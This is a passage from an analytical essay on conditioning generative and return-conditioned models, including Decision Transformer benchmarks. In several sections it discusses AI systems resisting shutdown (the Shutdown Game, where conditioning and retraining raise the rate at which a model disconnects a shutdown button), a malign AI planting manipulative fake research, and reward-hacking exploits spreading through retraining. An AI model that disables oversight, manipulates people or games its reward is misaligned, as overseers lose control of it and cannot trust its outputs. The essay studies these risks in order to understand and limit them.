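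The training data need not contain any such AI, since the model only has to assign some probability to its existence. The model need not be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

### How improbable a request can be

Hubinger and colleagues derive a limit from this comparison. If a user conditions on an observation to which the model assigns a lower probability than to the existence of a malign superintelligent AI, the user should expect the model to output what that AI would write. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a related forum post, states the same argument in terms of odds. Conditioning on something that would happen naturally with probability x multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x.

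Both versions assume that the AI would almost certainly make the condition come true. Suppose the model assigns a one in 1,000 chance that a malign AI already exists, and the user asks for something that people would achieve with a probability of one in 10,000. If the AI would certainly bring it about, the odds are about ten to one that the AI is responsible. If the AI would do so only once in 100 cases, the odds are about one to ten.

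The probability is near one only if the AI knows that people use predictors in this way, guesses what they will ask for, can fake it, and wants to. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists most of these conditions as assumptions and offers some motives. For instance, the AI might suspect that it exists only in a simulation, and put a message into the simulated research for the people running it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that not every malign AI would want to do this, and note that the limit falls in proportion if the probability is below one.

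The limit therefore seems to me a worst case rather than a forecast. An AI with some unrelated goal has little reason to publish fake research on a particular date, so counting it in full overstates the probability of the malign explanation. The ratio is still sound. As the user asks for increasingly unlikely results, the probability of the human explanation keeps falling, while that of the malign one falls only to a floor set by the AI's ability and motive to fake the result.

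The forum post also considers why anyone would take such a risk. Suppose a plan has a 9% chance of working if people carry it out, and the model gives a 10% chance to a manipulative AI existing in the world it predicts. Conditioning on the plan's success then produces a world without such an AI about 45% of the time, and people can copy its solution. This is a better option than carrying out the plan directly only if the plan's failure would be as bad as reading the manipulative output. The calculation also assumes that no such AI exists in the real world and that the copied solution works.

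### Careful conditioning

Most of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues consider are meant to raise the probability of a human author relative to that of a malign AI. The simplest is to ask only about the near future, which leaves little time for anyone to build a dangerous system. They admit that this can backfire. People are much less likely to achieve something great within a month than within ten years, so the probability of a human author may fall more than that of a malign AI.

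A user can instead describe a world in which AI development has stalled. Suggested causes include a disaster that destroys chip factories, a solar flare, and a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. But describing a future event can't rule out an AI that already exists in secret, so the risk can't fall below the model's probability that one exists. The risk also depends on the probability the model assigns to the disaster, which may differ from the user's estimate. If the model has learned enough about international politics to assign nuclear war a very low probability, the request is riskier than the user thinks.

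Developers could lower the floor by training only on older data and asking only about the past, when a secret superintelligence was less plausible. In the arcade example, this is like cutting the optimizer's prior from one in 1,000 to one in a billion. But the model would lack recent data, and the user could ask about much less. Developers could instead keep the recent data and ask about a past that never happened, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. However, training data up to 2022 contains plenty of evidence that there was no war, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign that an AI had manipulated the record.

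It might also be possible to accept an AI author but make a well-behaved one more likely, by writing a prompt that describes a world in which every major laboratory used a safe method to build its systems. One objection is that the user would have to know of a safe method, and could then use that method directly. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can also describe more cooperation and testing than the real world has. They still see this approach mainly as a backstop in case attempts to exclude AI authors fail.

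Two further ideas concern the data and the number of requests:

- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, nobody knows how to control what a model generalizes from it, and a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
- Users could split a problem into many modest requests and run them in parallel. If each run has an independent chance p of returning a malign AI's output, they should expect to meet one after roughly 1/p runs. They also can't feed one run's answer into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself a very improbable thing to condition on.

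The last option is to ask for less. A user could try increasingly improbable conditions in order and stop when the answers stop improving, because further improbability would add risk without adding ability. Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning might reach the best work that any group of humans could do, and that nothing beyond this is safe to ask for. If the model can already do better than people, drawing out that ability requires another method.

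All these remedies require the user to estimate the probability the model assigns to a request, which may be hard. For predictions about the future, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model directly, but they expect this to be much harder for worlds that differ from the present.

### Do real models infer authors this well?

This reasoning assumes a predictor that has sensible priors and updates them correctly, and existing models may meet neither condition. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 newspaper excerpts, changed the dates, and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of Democrats winning midterm elections in years without midterms, and of snow in New York in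 July. A model that accepts a report of July snow in New York is unlikely to judge correctly whether a human or a machine wrote an essay. However, the test was informal, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

Inference about rare actors is also likely to be especially weak, because ignoring a type of actor that produced one record in a million barely raises the training loss. The network may therefore never learn to represent that type separately. In the arcade example, the extreme request produces an optimizer only if the network has learned both that the program exists and that it scores far better than people. If the network has instead blended the program's records with the experts', it will produce some average of the two, which may not play well.

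But language models do sometimes make inferences about an author from little evidence. Hubinger and colleagues asked a later GPT-3.5 model to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model began by stating that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable guess about what an article with that title would contain. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the model wrote what it presented as a full solution. The label changed the content, as Andreas's Professor Smith prompt did, but it did not ensure that the solution was any good.

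Marks and colleagues find a similar kind of inference when developers train a model further. On their account, each training example shifts the model towards the sort of character that would respond that way. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples contained the same code but the user had explicitly asked for it to be insecure. Someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, but a request makes it likely that they are just following instructions.

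These results show updating in roughly the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, but they don't show that the size of the update is right. That size is important in the arcade example, where the optimizer's prior determines whether its probability after an extreme score is 98% or 0.005%. A network might assign too little probability to optimizers because they were rare in its data, or too much probability to an AI author for any impressive text because its data contain so many stories about brilliant machines.

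## Does the conditioned model choose actions as a reward maximizer would?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action after a success in the same way as it gives the probability of each type of actor. For an accurate predictor in a given state,

P(action | success) = P(action) · P(success | action) / P(success).

Among the recorded actors in a given state, P(action) is the share who took the action, or its base probability. P(success | action) is the share of those who took the action who succeeded, and P(success) is the share of everyone in that state who succeeded. If an opening move wins half the time and players win a quarter of their games overall, conditioning on a win makes the move twice as likely. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rule for return-conditioned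 models, with the requested return in place of success.

A reward maximizer takes the action with the highest chance of success, however rare that action was in the records. A conditioned model also weighs how common each action was, so it repeats common mistakes that a maximizer would avoid. Suppose 99% of players begin by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them, and half of all surviving players win. Slapping the button lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%, so a maximizer never does it. A model conditioned on winning does it about 99% of the time, because nearly all the winners did.

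### The Shutdown Game

A thought experiment called the Shutdown Game applies this to an action that matters for safety. One player collects points over many turns. A second player can press a button at any time to shut the first player down, and the first player can disconnect the button. A maximizer disconnects it as soon as possible, since being shut down can only lose it points.

Suppose 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button, and those who did always succeeded. The behavior of a model conditioned on success then depends on how often the other players succeeded.

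| Chance of success if the button stays connected | Average chance of success | Chance that the conditioned model disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

Conditioning on success raises the rate of disconnection even if the model has no desire to survive. The rate only doubles when half of the players who leave the button connected succeed. When success is nearly impossible with the button connected, almost every successful record contains a disconnection, and the conditioned model behaves much like the maximizer.

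Much of the discussion of the game concerned how far the reassuring version generalizes. One objection was that users will ask for outcomes that are very unlikely without a disconnection, which moves the game towards the bottom of the table. The rule supports this objection. Another was that a small chance on each turn adds up. A constant 2% chance per turn would come to 64% over 50 turns. A defender of the game suggested lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely actions likelier. Halving it squares the odds on each turn, which would reduce the 64% to about 2%. But where disconnecting is already the likelier action, as in the bottom row, a lower temperature makes it even more likely.

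If the records come from agents already trained with standard reinforcement learning, the base distribution may contain the behaviour that conditioning is meant to avoid. With a 90% base rate of disconnection, conditioning on success gives a rate of about 95% even in the mild version of the game.

### How much one round of conditioning improves a policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the chance of success. He also shows that the policy this produces makes, to a first approximation, the largest gain possible without moving more than a certain distance from the old policy. The records determine that distance, which is larger when the choice of action makes a bigger relative difference to success.

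For a single decision, the distance that conditioning moves the policy equals the relative improvement in the success rate. In the mild Shutdown Game, conditioning raises the success rate from 50.5% to about 51%, a relative gain of about 1%, while a maximizer would reach 100%. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, the conditioned policy plays the better machine 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to always playing it.

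Russo calls the method conservative, partly because his measure of distance heavily penalizes moving probability onto rare actions. If the distance from the base policy is held to a fixed limit, the greatest probability that a policy can give to an action with base probability δ shrinks in proportion to the square root of δ. Under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of how far one distribution is from another, it shrinks only as 1/log(1/δ). But conditioning doesn't impose a fixed limit. In the bottom row of the table, one round moves disconnection from 1% to 91% and the success rate from 1.1% to 91%. The policy is conservative in the sense that it changes only when its success rate improves, but that improvement can come from disabling a shutdown button.

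### Retraining on successes

Developers often repeat the process. Russo notes that fine-tuning on a model's own best answers is now a core part of training language models after the prediction stage. Suppose a developer trains a model on the successful records from the mild Shutdown Game, keeps that model's successful runs, trains on those, and so on. The odds of disconnection start at 1 to 99 and double every round, because disconnecting succeeds twice as often as leaving the button alone. The probability of disconnection is 39% after six rounds, 56% after seven, and 91% after ten.

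*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives a general formula for a single decision. After k rounds of conditioning on success, an action's probability is proportional to its base probability times its chance of success raised to the power k. As k grows, differences in the chance of success outweigh differences in base probability, except that an action with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero. For a broad class of tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun prove that repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes.

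Convergence can be slow when the actions are almost equally good. With Russo's slot machines, it takes 230 rounds before the policy plays the better one 99% of the time. Both papers also assume exact updates, but in practice a developer trains on a finite sample. There is about a 37% chance that 100 runs of the original policy would contain no disconnections.

Russo also relates the process to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a developer collects fresh runs after every small update to the weights, training on successes moves the weights in the same direction as the simplest version of reinforcement learning, so the difference between predicting successes and being trained by reward disappears in the limit of small updates.

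*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) implements this loop for return-conditioned models. The model first trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and the program then fills a store with those that earned the highest returns. The model plays an episode with a high target return, the program adds the episode to the store in place of the oldest one, and training continues on the store. The program labels each episode with the return it earned instead of the one requested, so a failed attempt becomes an accurate record of a low return. A constraint also keeps the model's choices varied enough that it continues to try new actions.

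In the Shutdown Game, such a model would go through one step of the doubling pattern roughly each time its own runs replaced the contents of the store. Keeping some of the original data slows this down, and *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests reserving a fixed share, such as half, for the original human records. The disconnection rate in the mild version of the game then levels off at about 14%, because the original records keep pulling the base probability down. In the severe version, where only 0.1% succeed with the button connected, the rate still rises above 99%.

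Retraining can also fail to find a better action. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, built a one-step task in which an action is a number between −1 and 1 and the reward peaks at 0. The starting data contained only actions near the two ends, where the reward is low. The Online Decision Transformer never found the peak, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm found it quickly. That algorithm estimates how reward changes with the action, so it can move toward actions with higher reward. The return-conditioned model learns only which actions went with which returns, and its data had no examples of high returns, so it could find a better action only if a request for a high return happened to produce one.

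### Counting on luck

Suppose a player can take a sure 1 point or a gamble that pays 10 points 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. A maximizer of expected reward takes the sure point, because the gamble pays only 0.1 points on average. A model conditioned on a score of 10 behaves as if it were maximizing the chance of scoring exactly 10. It always gambles, however rarely the recorded players did, because only players who gambled ever scored 10.

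This failure comes from chance in the environment. The model can copy the choices in successful records, but not the luck that made some of them succeed. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with a modest target. One action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When the records come from random play, a third of the runs that earned 1 took the risky action. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17. Training on more data doesn't help, because the model is already predicting correctly.

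Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. Returns usually don't meet this condition. Their alternative, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups, with a training penalty that reduces how much information the groups contain about chance events. It then labels each trajectory with the average return of its group and trains a sequence model to predict actions from those labels.

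They tested ESPER against a Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of each action directly. There were three tasks, each with a best possible average score of 1:

- In the gambling task, ESPER and Conservative Q-Learning both scored 1.0, and the Decision Transformer scored −0.02.
- In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the player has to make a tile of 128, ESPER scored 0.81, Conservative Q-Learning 0.70 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. Raising the amount of data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer.
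- In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the right-hand column 20% of the time, and part of the data came from a player who always used that column. ESPER scored 0.99. The paper's table gives the Decision Transformer 0.8, but its text says that the model never averaged more than 0.2, so the size of this gap is unclear.

Paster and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the problem. They say it is hidden by the usual benchmarks, which are deterministic or nearly so. The results are good evidence that the problem occurs in trained networks, but they don't show how common it is on other tasks. The remedy also makes the model more like a reward maximizer, since the user now asks for a high expected return and gets the choices that lead to one.

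Luck also limits Russo's guarantee, which applies when users condition on the outcome that really matters. To apply it to returns, he scales them to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each one as the probability that a run counts as a success. Users more often choose a threshold and count every run above it as a success. Russo simulated a choice among 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine had an average payout of 0.5, with most payouts near 0 or 1, and one had an average of 0.9, with payouts close to that figure. Moderately high thresholds worked better than his scaled version, because the good machine passed them much more often than the others. A threshold of 0.99 favours the other 99 machines, which pass it about 6% of the time, against 1.5% for the good one. At such thresholds, conditioning gives a lower average payout than choosing at random.

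### When conditioning finds the best policy

A conditioned model does choose as a reward maximizer would when the environment is deterministic and the user asks for the best possible return. In a deterministic environment each action always has the same result, so no successful record is due to luck in the environment. Every action that would make the best return unreachable then has a conditional probability of zero. The model chooses only among actions that can still lead to that return, and the base probability decides between these equally good actions.

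Brandfonbrener and colleagues turn this into a bound with three conditions. At least a share α of the recorded runs from every starting state must have earned the requested return. Each action must lead to its usual result except with probability at most ε. And the target must fall by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. The average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

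ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. If ε is 0 and the request equals the best possible return, the policy is optimal.

The bound weakens quickly as the requested return becomes rarer. With 10 steps and ε at 0.001, if 10% of the records earned the requested return, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% did, it allows 10.2 points, which is more than the maximum and so guarantees nothing.

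Even a small amount of chance in the outcomes can make the conditioned model perform much worse than a reward maximizer. For example, one action succeeds 99% of the time, but only 1% of the recorded actors took it. The other succeeds 1% of the time, and 99% took it. Conditioned on success, the two actions are equally likely, because the difference in how often they were taken exactly cancels the difference in how often they succeed. The model therefore succeeds half the time, while a maximizer succeeds 99% of the time. Conditioning on a different return would not help, because the only other possible return is 0.

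Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, the records may not contain the necessary return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which asking for any return in the ordinary range favours the worse first move. Only a return above half the number of steps favours the better one, and in a 20-step task such a return occurs less than once in ten billion runs. A method that estimates the value of each state separately can work out a good route from its parts, without seeing a whole good run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that return conditioning can fail to combine pieces of different runs even with unlimited data, so it won't always produce stitched paths like those Chen and colleagues found on their graph.

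One experiment used recordings of a simulated point wandering at random across a plane. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded run had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn one. They did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, though not as well as the best value-based method. Value-based methods also did better on most of the standard benchmark datasets tested. The Decision Transformer did better than them on a small set of 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, where the behaviour was already good and the records covered few situations.

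### A limit on how much conditioning can raise the probability of harm

The base probability that holds back a conditioned model's performance also limits how likely it is to do something harmful. Let H now stand for a harmful event and E for the event that the user conditions on, which has probability p. The probability that both happen can't exceed the probability of H, so

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / p ≤ P(H) / p.

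Conditioning on the top 5% of runs, for example, can make any type of harm at most 20 times as likely as it was in the records. A harm that occurs once in a million runs would then occur at most once in 50,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the harmful action if that action scores best. The limit doesn't help when a harm is common in the records, since one that occurs in 5% of them could occur every time after conditioning.

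The same limit applies to a quantilizer, a design associated with the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected value and samples from the best few per cent of the base distribution, instead of taking the best action. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a return-conditioned model with a percentile target as an implementation of a quantilizer. The two differ when returns depend on luck. In the gamble for 10 points, suppose half of the recorded players gambled. A quantilizer that samples from the best half of the distribution always takes the sure point. The top 0.5% of recorded returns all come from winning gamblers, so a model conditioned on that percentile always gambles.

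The limit also holds only for sampling a complete record, and can fail when a model acts one step at a time in an environment that involves chance. In a variant of the Shutdown Game, the second player has to lift a cover before pressing the button, and does so in 10% of games. Players then fail unless they disconnect the button, which 1% of them do. If the cover stays down, they always succeed. So 90.1% of games succeed and 0.1% contain a disconnection, and by the formula conditioning should barely change the rate of disconnection. But once the cover is lifted, a model conditioned on success will always disconnect the button, because players who succeeded from that state all did. It therefore disconnects the button in 10% of games, 100 times the base rate. The rate is higher than the formula predicts because the cover is rarely lifted in successful records, but conditioning the model doesn't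 change how often the second player lifts it.

The limit still applies to each decision separately, with p as the chance of success at that moment. Once the cover is up, p is 1%, which allows a factor of 100. Russo points out that the mismatch vanishes when transitions are deterministic, as when a language model writes a text one word at a time. It can return when the model uses tools or talks to people, because the model doesn't control their responses. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* raises a related worry about quantilizers, that a series of individually ordinary actions can add up to a plan no human would have followed.

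### Fixed and percentile targets

A fixed target has less effect as the model improves. If 5% of the original runs scored at least 100 points, asking for that score can multiply the probability of an action by up to 20. Once retraining has raised the share to half, asking for it can at most double the probability. A percentile target rises with the model's performance, so the share of runs that meet it stays at 5% and the factor of 20 remains available in every round. A percentile target should therefore keep improving performance for longer, but it also keeps pushing the model towards any unintended route to a high score.

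Asking for exactly 100 points rules out runs that score far more, including most crude exploits. But Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who commented on the post, argued that an exploit that gives complete control of the score would also be the most reliable way to hit an exact number. If honest play ends on exactly 100 points in 2% of runs, and a player who can edit the score ends there every time, asking for 100 points multiplies the odds of editing by 50.

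In the same exchange, Branwen and the post's author disagreed about how quickly reward hacking would spread under a percentile target. Suppose one run in a store of 10,000 gets an enormous score through an exploit, and the user asks for the top 5%. Branwen expected a capable model to change its behaviour at once, because a single example would revise its estimate of what scores are possible. The post's author replied that the model learns to behave like past runs with the requested score, and that 499 of the 500 runs in the top 5% did not use the exploit.

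The conditional rule supports the author on the first step, giving the exploit a rate of 1 in 500, or 0.2%. But if the model's new runs then replace the whole store, 20 of them use the exploit, and its rate among the top 500 rises to 4%. It reaches 80% after a second replacement and 100% after a third. The exploit spreads gradually enough for someone to notice, as the author hoped, but if nobody does, it takes over within about 30,000 runs.

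The post's remaining option, the exponential bias, gives the same policy as the KL-penalized fine-tuning described earlier. The user doesn't set a value of p in advance, and a large enough reward can outweigh a low base probability, as long as it is above zero.

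## What happens when the model is asked for scores above those in its data?

If nobody in the records reached the requested score, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each action undefined, because the share of players with that score who took the action is zero divided by zero. Even a perfect predictor of the records would therefore have no basis for choosing an action. A trained network still outputs one, because the requested return is only a number in its input. It might continue the trend from weak play to strong play, imitate the best play in its data, or choose useless actions. Which of these it does matters for the worry about optimizers, since a user who wants exceptional ability will tend to ask for exceptional scores.

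### The records behind the Decision Transformer

janus claimed that the Decision Transformer reached leading results after learning from random trajectories. That is true of two toy problems in the work of Chen and colleagues, but not of the benchmarks on which they compared it with the strongest methods.

For the Atari games, they used 1% of the records that a standard reinforcement learning program had produced while it learned to play, which is 500,000 steps per game. These run from clumsy early play to competent late play. For the simulated robots they used three kinds of data from a public benchmark called D4RL:

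- "Medium" data come from a single policy that scores about a third as much as an expert.
- "Medium-replay" data are everything a program did on its way to that level.
- "Medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert.

The graph problem and a game called Key-to-Door use random data. In Key-to-Door, the player can pick up a key in the first room before crossing an empty second room. The player earns a reward at a door in the third room only if it has the key. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random trajectories, and 94.6% after 10,000. Conservative Q-Learning stayed at about 13%, because it has to pass information about the reward backwards through the empty room one step at a time.

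*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) ran the missing test, training the Decision Transformer on random data for three of the robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 3.9, plain imitation 2.9 and Conservative Q-Learning 10.1. All three scores are poor, but the return-conditioned model gained almost nothing from the random data.

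Decision Transformer's lead on the better data is also less secure than it first looked. Chen and colleagues reported that it averaged 74.7 over nine robot datasets, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, whose scores they copied from its original paper. When Emmons and colleagues reran Conservative Q-Learning on corrected versions of the same nine datasets, it averaged 80.6.

### Imitating only the best records

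If the model merely picks out the best records and copies them, a simpler program could do the same by discarding the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this by training an imitator on only the highest-scoring share of the data. On eight robot datasets, imitating the top 10% gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 39.5 for imitating all the data. So where data were plentiful, asking the model for a high score worked about as well as imitating only the best tenth of the records.

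The Atari results were different because there were few records. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, a model that imitated the top 10% of records scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. The top 10% contained only 50,000 steps, which is too few to learn from. Because the Decision Transformer is conditioned on return, it could also use the poor records to learn how the game works without copying the poor play.

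### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return over a wide range and plotted the return the model achieved. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker they matched almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues report that in the game Seaquest the model exceeded the best return in its data, which they took as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate.

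The Seaquest result is doubtful evidence that the model can exceed the scores in its data. *Decision Transformer* reports asking for 1,450 points, which it describes as about five times the best return in the dataset, and the model scored 1,129. But the same network scored 969 when it was trained without returns and given no target. On Qbert the requested score was 2,500, also described as about five times the maximum, which implies that the best return in the dataset was about 500. Plain imitation scored 2,464 there, and Conservative Q-Learning scored 14,012. An imitator is very unlikely to score five times the best of its examples, so the stated maximum is probably wrong.

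The more likely explanation is a difference in units. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used the same collection of Atari records in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, and they note that it stores rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 25 points counts as 1. If the stated maximum is a sum of clipped rewards and the achieved scores are in ordinary points, comparing them doesn't show whether the model extrapolated.

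Emmons and colleagues studied what happens between the skill levels in the data. They trained a plain two-layer network, instead of a transformer, on medium-expert data for Walker, where scores cluster around two values. Whatever score they requested, the network delivered one of the two. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The best request was slightly above expert level, but only because it made the network copy the expert. They had to tune the target separately for each task by trying values in the environment, and saw no reliable way to choose one from the data alone. On the random data, they settled on a target of 40, and the network averaged 3.8.

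The original Decision Transformer looks worse in a more recent comparison. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) found that several earlier return-conditioned models hardly responded to the requested score on HalfCheetah. On the HalfCheetah medium data, the typical gap between the score requested of the Decision Transformer and the score it achieved was 29. If the requests ran evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 43 would have a gap of about 30.

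This need not contradict the earlier plots. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, the measured gap was 31. A model that always scored 37, whatever the request, would have a gap of 32, while one that met every request up to 37 and scored 37 on higher requests would have a gap of 29. Nearly all of the error on this measure comes from requests above the highest score the model can reach. The medium data also come from one policy, so they contain little other behavior for a request to select.

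### Letting the model choose its own target

A target that is too high for the data can be useless and one that is too low wastes ability, so the choice needs information that a user may not have. Lee and colleagues trained a single model on 41 Atari games at once, where setting targets by hand would be laborious, and had the model propose them. They placed the return after the picture in each step of the sequence, so that the network learned to predict how many points were still to come. At run time the program does the following at every step:

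1. The network gives a probability to each possible return R, from −20 to 100.
2. The program multiplies each probability by exp(10 · (R + 20)/120) and samples a return from the result.
3. The network predicts an action for that return, and the program carries it out.

The second step treats the user's wish for expert play as evidence that favours high returns. It multiplies the odds of a return of 60 over a return of 20 by 28. If the network gave the higher return a probability of 1% and the lower one 99%, the program samples the higher one 22% of the time. If the network gave the higher one a probability of one in a million, the program samples it only about three times in 100,000. The target therefore stays within the range the network predicts is possible. It also falls automatically after a bad mistake, whereas a fixed target would stay too high to reach.

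*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* warns about this exponential bias, but here it can raise the probability of one return relative to another by a factor of at most about 22,000. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 128 returns and keeping the highest, which worked about as well.

The resulting model averaged 126% of human level over the middle half of its games' scores, while its training data averaged 101%. It beat the same network trained without returns in 31 of 41 games. In a number of games, though not all, its three best runs were well ahead of the best score in the data. Training on all the records worked better than training on the top 10%, as in the earlier Atari experiments.

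There are two reasons for caution about the margin over the data. The largest model was trained only once. It also played without a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the player's previous move, so if the recorded programs had to play with that setting on, the model had an easier game. Programs that specialized in one game still did better than the general model. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) studies how to set the target, which remains a research problem.

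### Joining good parts of different records

A model can score higher than all of its demonstrators using only knowledge that at least one of them had. One way is to join the good opening of one record to the good ending of another, as in the graph problem. How well this works depends on the score the user asks for.

Emmons and colleagues trained one network conditioned on returns and another conditioned on the goal's location. They tested both on mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, where the data contain many partial routes. The goal-conditioned network averaged 53.5 over six datasets, compared with 25.6 for the return-conditioned network and 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. Imitating only the successful runs gave 41.4. In the two datasets from the largest maze, the Decision Transformer scored 0.0 and 0.2, while the goal-conditioned network scored 32 and 37.

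They guess that a location carries spatial information that helps the network generalize, since part of a route to one place is useful practice for reaching places nearby. A return of 1 means only that the robot arrived. In the kitchen tasks, where a robot arm has to complete several chores, one dataset never shows all the chores done in sequence. On that dataset, the network given the goal scored 60, plain imitation scored 52, and the network given a return scored 1. Asking for a high return therefore works poorly when no record contains the required combination. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists joining trajectories as "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

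### Averaging out mistakes

The other way to outperform the demonstrators is to avoid their mistakes. Suppose every player in the records finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of ten bad moves at random. Each bad move then has a probability of 5%. A model that samples from its predictions plays as badly as the players did, but one that always takes the most probable move plays perfectly.

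*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this effect in chess. The researchers trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of human games from an online server. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, and gave none of them the rules or a picture of the board. To estimate each network's rating, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

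When the sampling temperature was near zero, so that the networks almost always took the most probable move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though a more detailed passage gives a figure closer to 1450 for the first. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should take more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000. The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that limit.

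Two further findings support the explanation that the model was averaging out errors. The researchers proved that when every demonstrator is equally likely to supply each example, ordinary sampling can't beat the best demonstrator, because the model's average reward is the average of theirs. They also found that lowering the temperature raised the weakest network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move, mostly in a few positions where the players tended to blunder. They suggest that the third network failed because stronger players vary less in their choices. Their figures are consistent with this, but cover only common positions, mostly openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique.

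The request plays no part in this result, since nobody told these networks to win. Averaging also fails where requests help, namely on mistakes that most players share. Suppose 60% of players choose a move that wins 20% of the time, and the other 40% choose one that wins 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model always makes the worse move. Conditioning on a win raises the better move from 40% to 67%, and lowering the temperature after that makes the model choose it every time. A model that does both can play better than any of its demonstrators in every position where some of them knew the right move. (Where wins depend on luck, a high request can still favour the wrong move, as Paster and colleagues showed.)

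Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors "does not offer any evidence" that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Adding a value function

Newer methods also train with an estimate of how good each action is. Yang and Zhang's Q-ALIGN DT adds a second network, the Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. During training, the program raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount. If a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request to one with a higher value, the program penalizes the difference. Otherwise the model trains as an ordinary predictor. The Q-function trains at the same time, on the assumption that later actions will be those the model predicts when asked for a somewhat higher return than was recorded.

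One theorem states that, for a fixed Q-function, the model's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. Asking for an enormous return would then amount to running a maximizer, but the theorem assumes data that cover every possible action, which real data never do. The penalty requires only that the estimated value never falls as the requested return rises, so a model could satisfy it while levelling off far below the maximum. A second theorem, about training the Q-function, guarantees the best policy only among actions that the data support.

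The experiments show that the method does draw out more than earlier models could:

| Measure | Decision Transformer | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over nine robot datasets | 76.2 | 95.2 |
| Score on HalfCheetah, medium data | 42.6 | 65.3 |
| Average gap between requested and achieved score | 21.4 | 9.0 |
| The same gap on HalfCheetah, medium-expert data | 19.8 | 1.2 |

The second row shows most clearly that the model can outperform its demonstrations, since the data come from a single mediocre policy and plain imitation of it scores about 43. The last row shows that the model can achieve requested scores between the medium and expert levels, which the network in *RvS* could not do on Walker. Yang and Zhang also asked the HalfCheetah model to run at particular speeds, a task it had never trained on, by changing only the requested return. It came much closer to those speeds than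 the Decision Transformer did.

But this skill comes from the value estimates, not from the request alone. The training objective now includes a term that depends on expected reward, so the network is no longer purely a predictor in the first section's sense. A method that picks whatever a learned value function rates highest will also exploit that function's errors. The Decision Transformer had no such function, which Chen and colleagues thought explained its stability. Yang and Zhang reduce the risk by using only the ordering of the estimates to decide whether to apply the penalty. They also request only moderate extra return during training, because a large increase can make training unstable.

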